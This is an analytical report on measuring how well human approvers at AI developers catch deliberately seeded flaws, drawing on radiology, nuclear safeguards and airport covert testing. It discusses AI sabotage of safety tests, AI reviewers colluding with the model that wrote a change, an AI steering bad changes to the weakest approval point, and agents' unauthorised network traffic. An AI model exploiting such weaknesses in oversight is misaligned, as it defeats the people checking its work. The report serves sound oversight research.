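People miss a larger share of targets when few items contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the items contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

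One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that they inspect less of an image before deciding nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they also become less willing to report a target, so false alarms tend to fall along with catches.

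Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of screening cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

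| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The two settings differed in ways other than prevalence, although Evans and colleagues argued that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

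The clinical half of this experiment is very close to a double-blind test of approvers. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. The system revealed a planted case only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and it kept the fictitious patients out of the official results. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. An AI inspectorate would similarly need the approvers' consent, well-disguised test cases and a reliable way to stop those cases from taking effect.

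If the effect carries over to code, inspectors who concentrate their flaws in a short test will overstate how well approvers perform in everyday work. Four of the ten changes in the worked example have flaws, so the approver is in roughly the position of a radiologist in the laboratory. In Evans and colleagues' study, the catch rate was 88% in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic.

Spreading the seeded flaws out helps, but it takes longer. If 10 of the 2,000 changes that the approval point handles each quarter have serious real flaws, adding 50 seeded flaws raises the flawed share from 0.5% to about 2.9%. To keep seeded flaws to 1% of changes, inspectors would have to spread the 50 over about 5,000 changes, which would take seven and a half months.

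It is unclear how strong the effect would be for approvers, because reading code for meaning is different from searching a picture. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the group with the correct task in between had only six people, and overall participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

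Airports use the effect deliberately, since projecting fake threats makes threats less rare and should help screeners stay alert to real ones. An inspectorate could do the same by planting flaws often. This would raise the catch rate, but if the planting continued at the same frequency all year, the extra attention would become part of the approvers' normal work and the catch rate would describe that work fairly. The rate would be misleading if inspectors planted many flaws for a month and then stopped, or if somebody applied it to approval points where inspectors planted none. Inspectors should therefore report the planting frequency alongside the catch rate. They could also plant flaws in 1% of changes at some approval points and 4% at others to measure how much the frequency affects the catch rate.

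### When an AI reviewer reads first

AI reviewers already read proposed changes before people do, at least at Anthropic. If the AI flags a seeded flaw and the human approver then blocks the change, she may not deserve the credit for catching it.

Suppose the AI reviewer catches a share *a* of the flaws, and the approver catches a share *h* of those the AI missed. Then

team catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

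If the AI catches 90 of 100 flaws (*a* = 0.90) and the approver catches two of the ten it misses (*h* = 0.20), the team catches 92%. An approver who followed the AI without opening anything would score 90%, only two points lower.

For most ordinary bugs, the team's catch rate is what matters. But the rule from Beijing requires human approval, and *h* better measures what the human contributes. *h* matters most when the AI reviewer fails. If the AI reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote a sabotaged change, it may share that model's aims or blind spots. Then *a* could be close to zero for such changes, and the team's catch rate would be about *h*. A team that caught 92% of ordinary flaws might catch only 20% of the sabotage.

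*a* varies widely between AI reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to scientific software. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. When the researchers compared models as reviewers, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes, so an approver working with one of them would have had many false alarms to sort through.

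Real bugs may be harder to catch. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which gives an *a* of about 0.33. With the same *h* of 0.20, the team would catch only about 47%.

The formula assumes that the approver never dismisses a correct warning from the AI. If she dismissed 5% of them, the team's catch rate would be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.02, or 87.5%, which is lower than the AI's 90% alone. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers dropped about 11% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised, though they were probably right to drop some of them.

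*h* may also be lower than the catch rate of a person working alone. Tufano and colleagues had some developers work without help and others start from a ChatGPT review that already contained, on average, 42% of the planted problems. If the developers with the ChatGPT review had still found half of what it missed, they would have reached 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50, or 71%. Their median was 50%, the same as without AI, which implies an *h* of roughly 0.08/0.58, or 14%. This estimate is crude because it mixes an average with a median and ignores the dropped issues, but the fall from 50% is large.

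The developers had mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT commented on. They saved no time either. ChatGPT was much weaker in 2024 than current models, so the exact figures are out of date, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

Tufano and colleagues suggested showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. The rule could apply to the most important changes at an approval point. This would slow the developer somewhat, but it would give inspectors separate scores for the approver alone and with AI help.

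A better AI reviewer may make the approver worse at catching flaws. Suppose 20 of 2,000 changes have flaws and the AI stops 18 of them. Only about one in a thousand of the changes that reach the approver is then flawed, and because of the low-prevalence effect, she will probably miss a larger share of those flaws. If *a* rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while *h* fell from 0.20 to 0.10, the team's catch rate would still rise from 92% to 95.5%. The developer could truthfully report an improvement even though human approval had become a weaker check.

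People may also have good reasons to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if a defect is missed. In one example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are defective. If a miss wasted 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, the threshold would be about one draft in 12,000. An approver who would never personally bear the consequences of a sabotaged safety test may check as if the 0.85% threshold applied, while everybody else would prefer her to use the lower one.

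Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked the figures in AI-written financial briefs. When the reviewer believed that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment did not test people, but it shows that overestimating reliability can lead a reviewer to miss errors it would otherwise catch.

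### Measuring what the approver adds

Inspectors could try to work out *h* from the team's score by rearranging the formula:

*h* = (team catch rate − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

The estimate of *h* is very sensitive to small errors in *a*. If the team catches 92% of the flaws and the AI catches 90%, *h* is 20%. If the AI really catches 88%, *h* is 33%, and if it catches 92%, *h* is zero. Overestimating *a* by two percentage points can make a useful approver look useless. The method also wastes most of the planted flaws. If inspectors plant 50 and the AI catches 45, only five test the approver.

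A better method is to plant flaws that the AI reviewer misses. Inspectors would run the reviewer on each candidate flaw several times and keep the flaw only if the reviewer missed it every time. For these flaws *a* is approximately zero, so the team's catch rate is *h*, and all 50 test the approver. AI reviewers can give different answers on different runs, so if the reviewer did catch a flaw during the test, inspectors would leave that flaw out of the approver's score. McAleese and colleagues' contractors applied a less strict version of this filter to the bugs they inserted.

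If an AI reviewer catches 90% of candidate flaws, inspectors would need to test about 500 to find 50 that it misses. They could reduce this work by focusing on the kinds of flaws it tends to miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with bugs that break a convention from outside the code, such as an insurance calculation that assumes every year has 365 days. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the subject and the model. Each experiment had only five short functions, so the results suggest where to look but don't give reliable catch rates.

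At an AI developer, a comparable flaw might be a safety test that runs correctly but uses a pass mark from an old version of the company's policy. An approver who knows the policy could catch it, but she might be less likely to catch a flaw deep in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, and one expert remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI found a problem. An approver and an AI reviewer who look in different places can work well together, but only if the approver still does her own review.

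The resulting score should be labelled as a catch rate for flaws that got past a strong AI reviewer, because these may be unusually hard for people too. Someone with an *h* of 20% on them might catch 60% of ordinary flaws. The collection also goes out of date whenever the developer changes its AI reviewer. A list of flaws that the reviewer misses would be very useful to a saboteur, so inspectors should guard it as closely as the answer key.

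### Whether people can keep up

A more basic objection is that AI will soon produce far more research than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 40 hours a week could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen projects a ratio of about a million to one by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. People would have to rely on AI-written summaries, and they would probably stop checking them once the first few turned out to be correct.

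Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, people would still fall far behind. But it counts everything the agents write, including their reasoning and failed attempts, and an approver has to judge only the changes they propose. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that checking time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and what happens if the work is wrong. A short answer with one new assumption may take days to check, longer than a long document on a familiar subject. These points weaken Lermen's calculation, but they aren't entirely reassuring, because an agent can change the meaning of a safety test in a single line.

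*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a sudden surge of monitoring alerts could overwhelm small human review teams while the agents keep working. An approval point is safer in this respect because the change waits until someone decides. A surge would therefore delay work instead of letting it through, at least until managers pressed the approvers to clear the queue.

To make the problem visible, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that two numbers be published for each new generation of frontier AI: how long the system took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed in advance. Each company would also publish what must be finished before it takes the next consequential step. They call questions about one system "review debt" if they are still open when work on the next system begins.

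In one reported example of how long understanding can take, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

The two numbers would be easy to publish and would reveal little about a system's design. But they measure only time, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a long review can still be a bad one. They treat a widening gap as a warning sign and do not propose a fixed limit. A company could also start counting building time late, or define the review so narrowly that it finishes early. Catch rates would provide some of the missing information about review quality. If the time to check fell from 30 days to 10 and approvers still caught 70% of seeded flaws of the same difficulty, they probably had better tools, whereas a drop in the catch rate to 40% would suggest they were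 probably rushing.

People don't have to approve everything, which is the best reply to the objection about speed. They could make fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to change a training process or promote a new model, and leave routine work to automatic checks. Ginns and colleagues' proposal works this way, and Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule about the next consequential step would fit it well. If only 200 of the 2,000 changes a quarter needed human approval at the approval point with five approvers, each approver would review 40 changes and have more than a day and a half for each.

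More time would probably help reviewers, and so would more expertise, judging by Dissanayake and colleagues' advanced programmers. But a large decision has more places where a flaw could be, and people who checked journal papers and whole research projects, which are also large, caught less than half of the planted errors. Several reviewers could check the same decision. If three people each had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, independently of one another, at least one would catch it 66% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

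People can plausibly review a small number of large decisions well, but the experiments don't yet show it. A developer could test this by varying how many changes each approver handles. If approvers caught 60% of seeded flaws when each handled 40 changes a quarter, but 20% when each handled 400, an agreement could limit the number of changes per approver. The developer would then have to hire more approvers or make fewer changes.

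## What catch rate would count as meaningful approval

Suppose inspectors plant eight flaws at an approval point and the approvers catch all eight. This 100% catch rate is not conclusive, because approvers who normally miss three flaws in ten would also catch all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

Inspectors can use statistics to calculate how many flaws they must plant to support a given claim about the approvers. Deciding which claim to require is harder, because that depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do and how well people can realistically perform.

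### How many flaws the approvers must catch

Let *c* be the approvers' true catch rate, meaning the share they would catch if inspectors could go on planting similar flaws indefinitely. If each flaw is an independent trial, the approvers will catch *n* flaws in a row with probability *c*ⁿ. To show that the true rate is above some threshold, inspectors can choose *n* so that approvers who are only at the threshold would get a perfect score at most 5% of the time:

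*c*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *c*.

Inspectors need at least 29 seeded flaws to test for a threshold of 90%. If the approvers catch all 29, inspectors can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 90%.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Flaws needed, with no misses | Time at 50 flaws a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 2 months |
| 95% | 59 | 3 to 4 months |
| 99% | 299 | About 18 months |

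The same formula gives the confidence bound, which is the lowest true catch rate that is still plausible given the result. After *n* catches and no misses, the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. An approver who catches eight flaws out of eight therefore has a bound of only about 69%. The approver in the worked example caught three out of four, and a slightly longer calculation that allows for the miss gives a bound of about 25%.

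Quality engineers call this rule the success run theorem, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, and plant-health inspectors use it to decide how much of a shipment to examine. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard under the international treaty on plant pests, includes the same sample sizes, 59 and 299. If an inspector examines 59 items from a large, well-mixed shipment and finds no pests, she can be 95% confident that less than 5% of it is infested.

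The IPPC notes that 95% confidence is common but that countries may choose another level. At 99% confidence, inspectors would need 44 flaws to demonstrate a 90% catch rate and 90 flaws to demonstrate a 95% rate.

An agreement should specify a number of flaws rather than a percentage of changes, because the number needed to support a given catch rate does not grow with the number of changes a developer makes. If inspectors planted flaws equal to 1% of changes, an approval point with 2,000 changes a quarter would get 20 flaws, and catching all of them would support a catch rate of 86%. An approval point with 200 changes would get two flaws, and catching both would support a catch rate of only 22%.

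But the low-prevalence effect is a reason to keep the percentage small. If seeded flaws made up only 1% of the 2,000 changes approvers see each quarter, inspectors would need almost four years to plant 299 of them at the approval point. By then the developer would have replaced most of the systems, and probably some of the approvers, so a 99% catch rate is close to impossible to demonstrate this way.

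Lenient scoring also increases the number of seeded flaws needed. The IPPC accounts for inspectors who overlook some pests. If they notice only 80% of infested items, they must examine 74 items instead of 59. The same adjustment would apply if a disputes panel wrongly excused one miss in five.

### Allowing a few misses

A test that allows no misses often fails good approvers. Approvers with a true catch rate of 95% will pass the 29-flaw test only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹), even though their rate is above the 90% the test is meant to demonstrate.

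Inspectors can make the test fairer by planting more flaws and allowing some misses. With 46 flaws and one miss allowed, approvers whose true rate is 90% pass with probability

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048,

which is still below 5%. With 61 flaws, inspectors can allow two misses.

| Test for a 90% catch rate | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
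| 29 flaws, no misses | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 flaws, one miss allowed | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 flaws, two misses allowed | 5% | 41% | 98% |

Even in the 61-flaw test, approvers who catch 95% of flaws fail more often than they pass. The OPCW's rule for designating laboratories makes it hard for good laboratories to pass for the same reason. An inspectorate that wants good approvers to pass reliably has to plant hundreds of flaws or set the threshold well below the catch rate it hopes for.

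### A limit on false alarms

Approvers can reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything. Requiring them to name each flaw makes this harder, but they could still attach a long list of possible defects to every change and sometimes be right.

The approval point with 2,000 changes a quarter might receive ten with serious real flaws. If approvers catch nine of them but have a false-alarm rate of 20%, they will also reject about 400 sound changes. Only about one rejection in 45 will then be for a serious flaw, and managers will probably start to overrule the approvers routinely. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one rejection in 12 will be for a serious flaw.

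Breast-cancer screening has the same problem, because a radiologist can find more cancers by calling more women back for further tests. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* reviewed 11 sets of guidelines on breast screening. All 11 measured quality by the share of mammograms that lead to a recall, and ten also used the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. *Breast screening mammograms* (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014) reports that the British programme's targets are a recall rate below 7% at a woman's first screening and below 5% at later ones. The actual rates in the study were 9.1% and 3.6%.

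*Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* shows how a catch rate can be misleading without the false-positive rate. After six months of training, radiographers, who normally take the images, found a median of 73% of the cancers in a deliberately difficult test, but their false-positive rate was almost 50%. The radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in American clinics caught 13 of the 15 cancers with a false-positive rate of 39%.

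A 20% limit on approvers' false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes they wrongly reject, might be a reasonable start. Inspectors could check this rate on ordinary changes, without planting flaws, as long as somebody investigates each rejection. If approvers wrongly reject no more than six of 60 sound changes, inspectors can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 20%. Approvers with a true rate of 5% would pass this test 97% of the time, and those with a true rate of 10% would pass 61% of the time.

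The limit on false alarms should be looser than the ones in breast screening, where a false alarm can frighten a patient. But a limit is still necessary, and a pass should require meeting both it and the minimum catch rate.

### When the same few people see all the flaws

The calculations so far treat every flaw as an independent trial, but flaws sent to the same reviewer are not independent, because someone who skims one change is likely to skim the next.

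Suppose five approvers share the work equally at an approval point, and they differ as much as possible, with four catching every flaw and one catching none. The true catch rate is 80%. If inspectors happen to send all 59 flaws to one approver, there is an 80% chance that it is one of the four who catch everything. Inspectors would then see a perfect score and wrongly announce 95% confidence in a catch rate above 95%. With 59 independent trials and a true rate of 80%, a perfect score would happen about twice in a million tests.

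Real approvers will differ less than this, and inspectors can spread the flaws among them. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for what remains. If each approver sees *m* flaws, and the results for one person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* flaws are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 60 flaws, five approvers and a correlation of 0.2, each approver sees 12 flaws, and the 60 are worth only about 19. A perfect score would then support a catch rate of about 85% instead of 95%. Nobody has measured the correlation for approvers at AI developers, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but inspectors could estimate it after a few rounds.

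Testing each approver separately would avoid the problem but take too long. Showing that each of the five catches more than 90% would need 29 flaws per person, or 145 in total, which would take about nine months at 50 a quarter. Even if all five had a true catch rate of 95%, the chance of them all passing would be less than one in a thousand. It is more practical to score the approval point as a whole, give each approver a share of the flaws that matches their share of the work, and check whether one person accounts for most of the misses.

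Similar flaws cause the same difficulty. If 20 of 59 flaws count missing results as passes, an approver who knows that trick will probably catch all 20. If inspectors counted those 20 as one trial, there would be 40 trials in total, and a perfect score would support a catch rate of about 93%. WADA treats errors with a shared root cause the same way.

### How misses add up

A 95% catch rate sounds high, but a developer makes many changes. If 20 flawed proposals reach approvers who catch 95% of flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is

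1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If approvers review 20 real flaws and catch each one independently, the chance that they miss at least one is 88% at a catch rate of 90% and 18% at a catch rate of 99%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a catch rate of about 99.5%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 569 seeded flaws without a miss, or almost three years at 50 a quarter.

The calculation assumes that nothing changes after a catch. This is realistic for ordinary bugs, which an approver sends back for correction before moving on to the next change. Sabotage by an AI should be different, because the first catch ought to stop the work and start an investigation. If it does, the AI gets something through only if its first attempt succeeds, which has a 5% chance against a 95% catch rate.

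How the developer responds to a catch therefore matters about as much as the catch rate. But approvers often can't tell sabotage from a mistake, and a developer that treated every serious flaw as possible sabotage would stop work very often. The developer could compromise by investigating every serious flaw that looks as if it would have helped an AI avoid oversight, such as a disabled monitor.

### How nuclear inspectors decide what is enough

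The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It can't measure every container, so it starts from a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

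Inspectors then choose a detection probability, which is the chance that they would find at least one falsified container if somebody had diverted that amount. The IAEA calculates the number of containers to check as

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

where *N* is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a diversion that inspectors are prepared to accept, and *D* is the smallest number of containers that somebody would have to empty.

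For example, suppose a store has 500 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wants to take 8 kg has to empty at least four cans. Inspectors would have to check 219 cans for a 90% probability of detecting this, 80 for 50%, and 28 for 20%. The IAEA commonly uses all three levels. If each can held 0.1 kg, someone would have to empty 80 cans to get the same amount, and inspectors would need to check only 15 for a 90% detection probability. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation would save at most three samples.

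A diverter could also take a little from many cans, since small losses are harder to measure. The IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability for a range of strategies and reports the lowest, as Bevill, Krieger and colleagues explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. They extend the method to diverters who combine material from several stores. In their invented example of an enrichment plant, the lowest probability is about 11%, for a diverter who takes uranium from two of the three kinds of cylinder.

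An AI inspectorate should also focus on the worst case. Suppose a developer has three approval points with catch rates of 95%, 95% and 40%. The average is 77%, but an AI trying to get a bad change approved would send it to the third if it could choose. The developer's overall result should therefore depend mainly on its weakest approval point.

An equivalent of the significant quantity is much harder to find. If an act of sabotage needs *D* flawed changes to get past the approvers, and they catch each one independently with probability *c*, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*D*. The catch rate needed for a 90% chance of detection depends heavily on *D*.

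| Flawed changes the sabotage needs | Catch rate for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 21% |

How much protection a given catch rate provides depends on how many bad changes serious sabotage requires. If it requires at least ten, approvers who miss most flaws would still provide fairly good protection, but they would not if one is enough. Experts have not agreed on a number, and it is not clear that they could. A threshold is easier to set for plutonium, because it can be weighed and any bomb made from it needs a certain amount. A single altered line in a safety test might do nothing, or it might lead a company to release a dangerous model, depending on the model and on what other checks there are. Any agreed number might also go out of date as AI systems improve.

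The nuclear figure is itself open to dispute. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon needs between 3 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. The IAEA's 8 kg figure includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, which may explain part of the gap. Though imperfect, the figure has been useful because inspectors can plan around it. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* treats the significant quantity as settled and the detection probability as still open to interpretation, whereas for AI both are open.

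The IAEA also estimates that a country could turn diverted plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. These times determine how soon inspectors need to detect a diversion. An AI agreement could likewise set shorter deadlines for testing approvers who review changes that will soon affect a model release, because a catch rate reported a year after the release would do little to prevent harm.

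### Choosing a threshold

Without an agreed significant quantity, negotiators could base the threshold on how severe the flaw is, what people have shown they can do, or how much risk the negotiators will tolerate.

A threshold based on severity might require approvers to catch 95% of flaws that disable a safeguard or falsify a safety test, but only 50% of those that spoil an internal speed comparison. The IPPC uses similar reasoning when it suggests that a country may want more confidence about plants for planting than about plants for eating. However, each level of severity needs its own flaws. If inspectors divide 50 flaws evenly among five levels, even catching all ten at one level supports only a claim that the catch rate there is at least 74%. Two levels are probably the most a quarterly test can support.

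American researchers have proposed judging radiologists against other radiologists. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* uses data from seven mammography registries, in which the middle 80% of doctors found between 2.4 and 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings. The proposed threshold is 2.4, which nine in ten doctors exceed, and a doctor's performance is adequate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is above it. By a rough calculation, a doctor at the median of 4.4 per 1,000 would have to read about 4,200 mammograms to meet this standard.

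Approvers could be compared with the pilot reviewers who grade the flaws. If skilled pilot reviewers with plenty of time catch 60% of a set of flaws, it would be unreasonable to demand 90% from an approver. But people who check code and research often miss more than half of the planted errors, so a threshold based on their performance could certify an approval process in which approvers do about as well as anyone can but still let most serious flaws through.

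A threshold based on tolerable risk depends on how many seriously flawed changes governments will accept being approved each year. If 40 reach the approvers and governments will tolerate two getting through, approvers need a catch rate of 1 − 2/40, or 95%. This is the most logical of the three thresholds, since the purpose of the rule is to prevent harm, but nobody knows how many flawed changes there are. If there were 200, the same tolerance would require a catch rate of 99%, which inspectors could hardly ever demonstrate.

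A sensible compromise would be to start with a threshold of 50% for flaws that most pilot reviewers catch, and to aim for 90% on the most severe ones. Below 50%, a flawed change is more likely than not to get through, so it is hard to call the approval meaningful. A 50% threshold is also easy to test. If approvers catch at least 32 of 50 flaws, inspectors can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 50%, and approvers with a true rate of 70% would reach 32 about 86% of the time.

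A 50% catch rate is too low to show that a developer is safe, so people may object that it is far too low for changes that might be dangerous. But if inspectors required 90% on every flaw from the start, almost every approval point would probably fail, and the results would not distinguish developers that review carefully from those that barely review at all. Someone who thinks AI self-improvement is too dangerous might reply that developers should stop if people can't catch 90% of the flaws. That position is coherent, and poor results in the first few rounds would strengthen it.

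### Pass, inconclusive or fail

With only 50 flaws, many results will be too close to the threshold to justify a pass or a fail. Inspectors should therefore have three verdicts. An approval point passes if the result gives 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above the threshold, and fails if it gives 95% confidence that the rate is below it. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Verdict | Flaws caught out of 50, threshold 50% | Flaws caught out of 50, threshold 90% |
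|---|---|---|
| Pass | 32 or more | 49 or 50 |
| Inconclusive | 19 to 31 | 41 to 48 |
| Fail | 18 or fewer | 40 or fewer |

The inconclusive range is wide. At the 90% threshold, approvers with a true catch rate of 95% would pass 28% of the time and otherwise almost always get an inconclusive result. Those with a true catch rate of 80% would fail 56% of the time and almost never pass.

If a result is inconclusive, inspectors can plant more flaws. The standards body ISO (2022) has a two-stage plan for audits where inspection is expensive. The auditor accepts if the first sample has no defects, rejects if it has many, and otherwise takes a second sample and decides on the total. For approvers and a threshold of 90%, inspectors could pass an approval point immediately if it missed no more than one flaw in 50. If it had neither passed nor failed, they could plant 50 more and pass it if it missed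 no more than four of all 100. Approvers with a true rate of 95% would then pass about 49% of the time instead of 28%, while those at exactly 90% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

Inspectors have to fix these numbers in advance. If a developer could repeat the 29-flaw test until it passed, approvers with a true catch rate of 90% would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The IPPC forbids plant-health inspectors from repeating a sample just to get a different result.

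An approval point can also fail by chance, and a large developer might have many approval points. Suppose there are 40, each with a true catch rate of exactly 90%. Each has about a 2.5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. When the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing, it usually keeps the probability of a false alarm to around 1%, which limits how many false leads its inspectors must follow up. An AI inspectorate could similarly reduce each approval point's chance of failing to about 0.9% by setting the threshold for a fail at 11 misses instead of ten.

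The consequences should match the strength of the evidence. If an approval point passed, the developer could continue as before, with fewer planted flaws in the following quarters. ISO's plans similarly allow smaller samples when the inspector already has good reason to trust what she is inspecting. If it failed, the developer would have to explain the misses, as OPCW laboratories do, and stop making self-improvement steps through that approval point until it had fixed the cause and passed a new test. If every approval point failed, all such steps would stop, as the red line implies when there is no meaningful approval.

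Governments will probably argue most about inconclusive results. Those that think developers should have to prove their approvers are competent will want to count an inconclusive result as a fail, while those that think inspectors should have to prove a violation will want to count it as a pass. A compromise is to let work continue while inspectors plant the second batch of flaws, but require a second approver for the most consequential changes. If the result is still inconclusive after 100 flaws, that requirement could become permanent. This would give the developer a reason to improve its reviews without anyone accusing it, on weak evidence, of breaking the agreement.

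### What a pass leaves unproved

A pass is evidence that approvers notice flaws and act on them, but much weaker evidence that they could stop something the company badly wants to do.

Most planted flaws will be in small changes that nobody is waiting for. When an approver blocks one, an AI agent rewrites a script and the work goes on. An approver who can block a change like that may have no authority to block a new flagship model a week before its launch. Inspectors should therefore ask what happened to the real changes that approvers rejected. If approvers rejected 60 changes in a quarter and managers put 45 of them into effect anyway without corrections, the approvers are only advisers, whatever their catch rate. An agreement could require a developer to report every such override to the inspectorate, with a reason.

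The approvers may also have enough time on most days but too little just before a release, when the changes probably matter most. Suppose each approver usually reviews six changes a day, but 25 a day in the two weeks before a release. If inspectors spread 50 flaws evenly over the quarter, about eight will arrive during those two weeks. Approvers who caught three of those eight and 40 of the other 42 would have an overall catch rate of 86%, well above the 50% threshold, but their catch rate just before the release would be only 38%. To detect this, inspectors could plant extra flaws in busy periods and report those results separately.

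Commercial pressure is harder to test. A double-blind test captures some of it, because the approver believes the flaw is real and may let it through to meet a deadline. But few developers would let inspectors plant a flaw in the final decision to release a major model, where the pressure is greatest. An approver who owns shares in the company, and whose manager is responsible for the launch, might find every flaw in the training scripts and still approve the release.

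Inspectors would have to look for this pressure in contracts and personnel records. They could find out who sets the approvers' pay, whether bonuses depend on release dates, and what happened to the careers of people who refused to approve something important. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators' pay not depend on their findings would suit approvers too, but it would not remove the pressure entirely, since people who work at a company usually want it to succeed.

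## How a good score could be faked

A developer could get a high catch rate without carefully reviewing all its changes. Someone could warn approvers that a test is coming, send the test items to the best reviewers, learn to recognise planted flaws by their style, or steal the answer key. The developer could also review the changes it declares honestly, but send the important changes through a route that inspectors don't know about. Its government might help it cheat, because a failed test could halt some of the country's most valuable work.

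Most of the countermeasures are inferences from airport security, anti-doping and simple statistics.

### Warning the approvers

Undercover testers from the US government try to get simulated weapons past airport screeners. At San Francisco, a private company, Covenant Aviation Security, did the screening under the Transportation Security Administration, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) confirmed that between August 2003 and May 2004, staff followed testers on security cameras and on foot, then told checkpoints where the testers were and what they looked like.

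The practice grew out of managers' fairly reasonable wish for the camera room to be able to track anyone who got through security. In February 2003, a breach had forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, at an estimated cost of $800,000, and journalists then ran their own unauthorised tests. TSA managers denied telling anyone to broadcast testers' descriptions, but Covenant's staff gave evidence that a manager had. The broadcasts stopped after a Covenant employee refused to make them, but checkpoint supervisors were still told when a test was starting until January 2005.

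In April 2006 a warning spread much further. The inspector general's testers had reached the third of 14 airports when a TSA office sent about 388 staff around the country an email describing one of the testers, their fake identity cards and their boarding passes with altered dates. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), a senior TSA official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. It reached officials at three airports the testers had yet to visit. Nobody told the inspector general, who could have changed the testers or their methods.

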